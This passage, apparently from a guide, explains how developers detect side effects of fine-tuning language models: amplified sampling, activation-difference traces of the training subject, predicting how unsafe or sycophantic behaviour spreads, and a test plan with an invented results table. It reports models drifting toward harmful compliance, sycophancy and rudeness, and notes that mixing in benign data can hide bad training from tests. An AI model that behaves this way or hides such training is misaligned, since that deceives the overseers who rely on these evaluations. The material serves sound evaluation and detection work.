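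The researchers sample a word from the amplified scores, add it to the text and repeat. The formula resembles the scaling of weight differences, but it changes the output scores rather than the weights. In terms of probabilities, it multiplies each word's new probability by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no", and training raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 4%. With $\alpha = 1$, "yes" gets a weight of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 and "no" gets 0.96 × (0.96/0.99) ≈ 0.93. After rescaling, "yes" has a probability of about 15%. Many small exaggerations like this add up over a whole answer.

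Goodfire tested the method on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning, using a request to say something harmful to one's parents about a birthday party. Before this training, the model refused in all 50,000 samples, and by the end it complied in 1 of every 100. After only 5% of the training, ordinary sampling still gave no harmful answers in 50,000, but amplified sampling with $\alpha = 20$ gave one in every 25. The method therefore detected the change long before ordinary sampling could. Most of the answers counted as harmful were fairly mild, such as hoping that the parents would forget the birthday.

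An amplified answer doesn't show how often the unamplified model will behave the same way in practice, or whether it ever will. The answer comes from an exaggerated version of the model, and each exaggerated word makes the next one less typical of the unamplified model. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. The OLMo forecast came true, but this was one prompt and one training run. A developer should treat an amplified answer as a lead, write new questions about the behaviour, and count how often the unamplified model shows it.

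### Traces of the training data

A developer may not know the subject of a model's fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the subject can often be identified from the model's activations, even while it processes unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random passages through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five word fragments.

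They then translated these average differences into words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers included cats in its joke.

In a fairer test, an AI agent tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. When it had these traces and could ask each model five questions, it identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions. Another language model graded the answers, but the result was similar with several different graders.

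The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant part, models generally did worse on their training data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and when there were as many unrelated documents as training examples, the agent generally failed. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

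The method should therefore work best on models trained narrowly for experiments and worst on models trained on the varied data that companies use. Mixing in harmless data can hide the effects of bad training from ordinary behavioural tests, and it may hide these traces too. The same finding is a reason to be cautious about research that edits narrowly trained models, since their activations may be unusually easy to read and change.

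### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If developers could predict side effects, they would know better where to look. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with many different settings on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed a simple relationship:

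$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With invented values of $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the predicted home repair rate would be 62%.

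A single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the researchers' main comparison. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. The median share of variation explained was then 94% for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 sometimes differed from the other models. After training on unsafe sports advice, for example, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

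The learning rate, the length of training and the size of the adapter had little effect on how far a behaviour spread for a given amount learned. Changing these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Training only three of the last layers usually let a model learn the narrow behaviour with less spread to other subjects. This did not work for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

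A developer can use such a line only after measuring several models on both subjects. The line predicts only how one behaviour spreads to new subjects, so a developer can't use it to discover that training for sarcasm might increase hostility. To find that kind of side effect, the developer still has to test traits that the training wasn't meant to change, as *Side Effects of Character Training* did with EigenBench.

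### A test plan for one edit

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop giving up correct answers when users object. The developer trains an adapter on conversations in which a teacher model politely keeps its answer after an objection. The developer also trains a control adapter, with the same settings and amount of training, on the original model's replies to the same objections. The same teacher rewrites these replies without changing whether they give in. The developer trains three adapters of each kind with different random seeds, since a single run could be unusual.

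Before training, the developer decides what to measure and how large a side effect would be acceptable.

| What to test | How |
|---|---|
| Target trait | New questions on several subjects, with mistaken objections and with valid corrections |
| Other traits | Rudeness, warmth, honesty, self-interest and willingness to help with harm |
| Abilities | Knowledge, reasoning and following instructions |
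| Prompts resembling the training data | The tests of other traits again, after a user has objected to something |
| Long conversations | Eight turns in which the user keeps objecting, scored at each turn |

The valid corrections would show whether the model contradicts everyone. Repeating the tests after an objection checks for side effects that appear only in the context the adapter was trained on.

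The number of questions a developer needs depends on the margin. The developer needs a standard error of about 1.7 points to have an 80% chance of showing that a trait moved by less than 5 points when it hasn't moved at all. In Kaplan's comparison of Llama before and after training on correct advice, 30 questions gave a standard error of about 3.9 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the developer would need roughly 150 questions for each trait.

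The original, edited and control models answer every question twice on the same server, with reasoning on and off if they support it. To check the LLM judge, people label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The developer keeps every answer so that a better judge can score it later. The invented results below are averages over the three seeds, and side effects of up to 5 points are considered acceptable.

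| Measure | Original | Control | Edited | Edited minus control (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 50% | 44% | 12% | −32 (−38 to −26) |
| Accepts a valid correction | 96% | 95% | 82% | −13 (−18 to −8) |
| Rude replies | 2% | 3% | 4% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
| Rude replies after an objection | 3% | 4% | 15% | +11 (+7 to +15) |
| Knowledge questions right | 67% | 66% | 65% | −1 (−3 to +1) |
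| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 82% | 80% | −2 (−9 to +5) |

The edit had the effect the developer wanted, although 6 points of the 38-point improvement came from the training procedure. It also made the model stubborn when users were right and rude after an objection. The ordinary rudeness test would have missed this rudeness. The change in the model's knowledge stayed within the margin. The comparison for harmful requests is unresolved because the true change could be a fall of 9 points.

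Comparing the edited model with the control shows where a change came from, but the developer must also compare it with the original, because users will be using the edited model. The edited model's refusal rate on harmful requests is 10 percentage points lower than the original's. Most of that drop also appears in the control, so better examples of polite disagreement would probably not fix it. The developer should add examples of accepting valid corrections, disagreeing courteously and refusing harmful requests, then test the next version on new questions, because the old ones have now influenced the training data.
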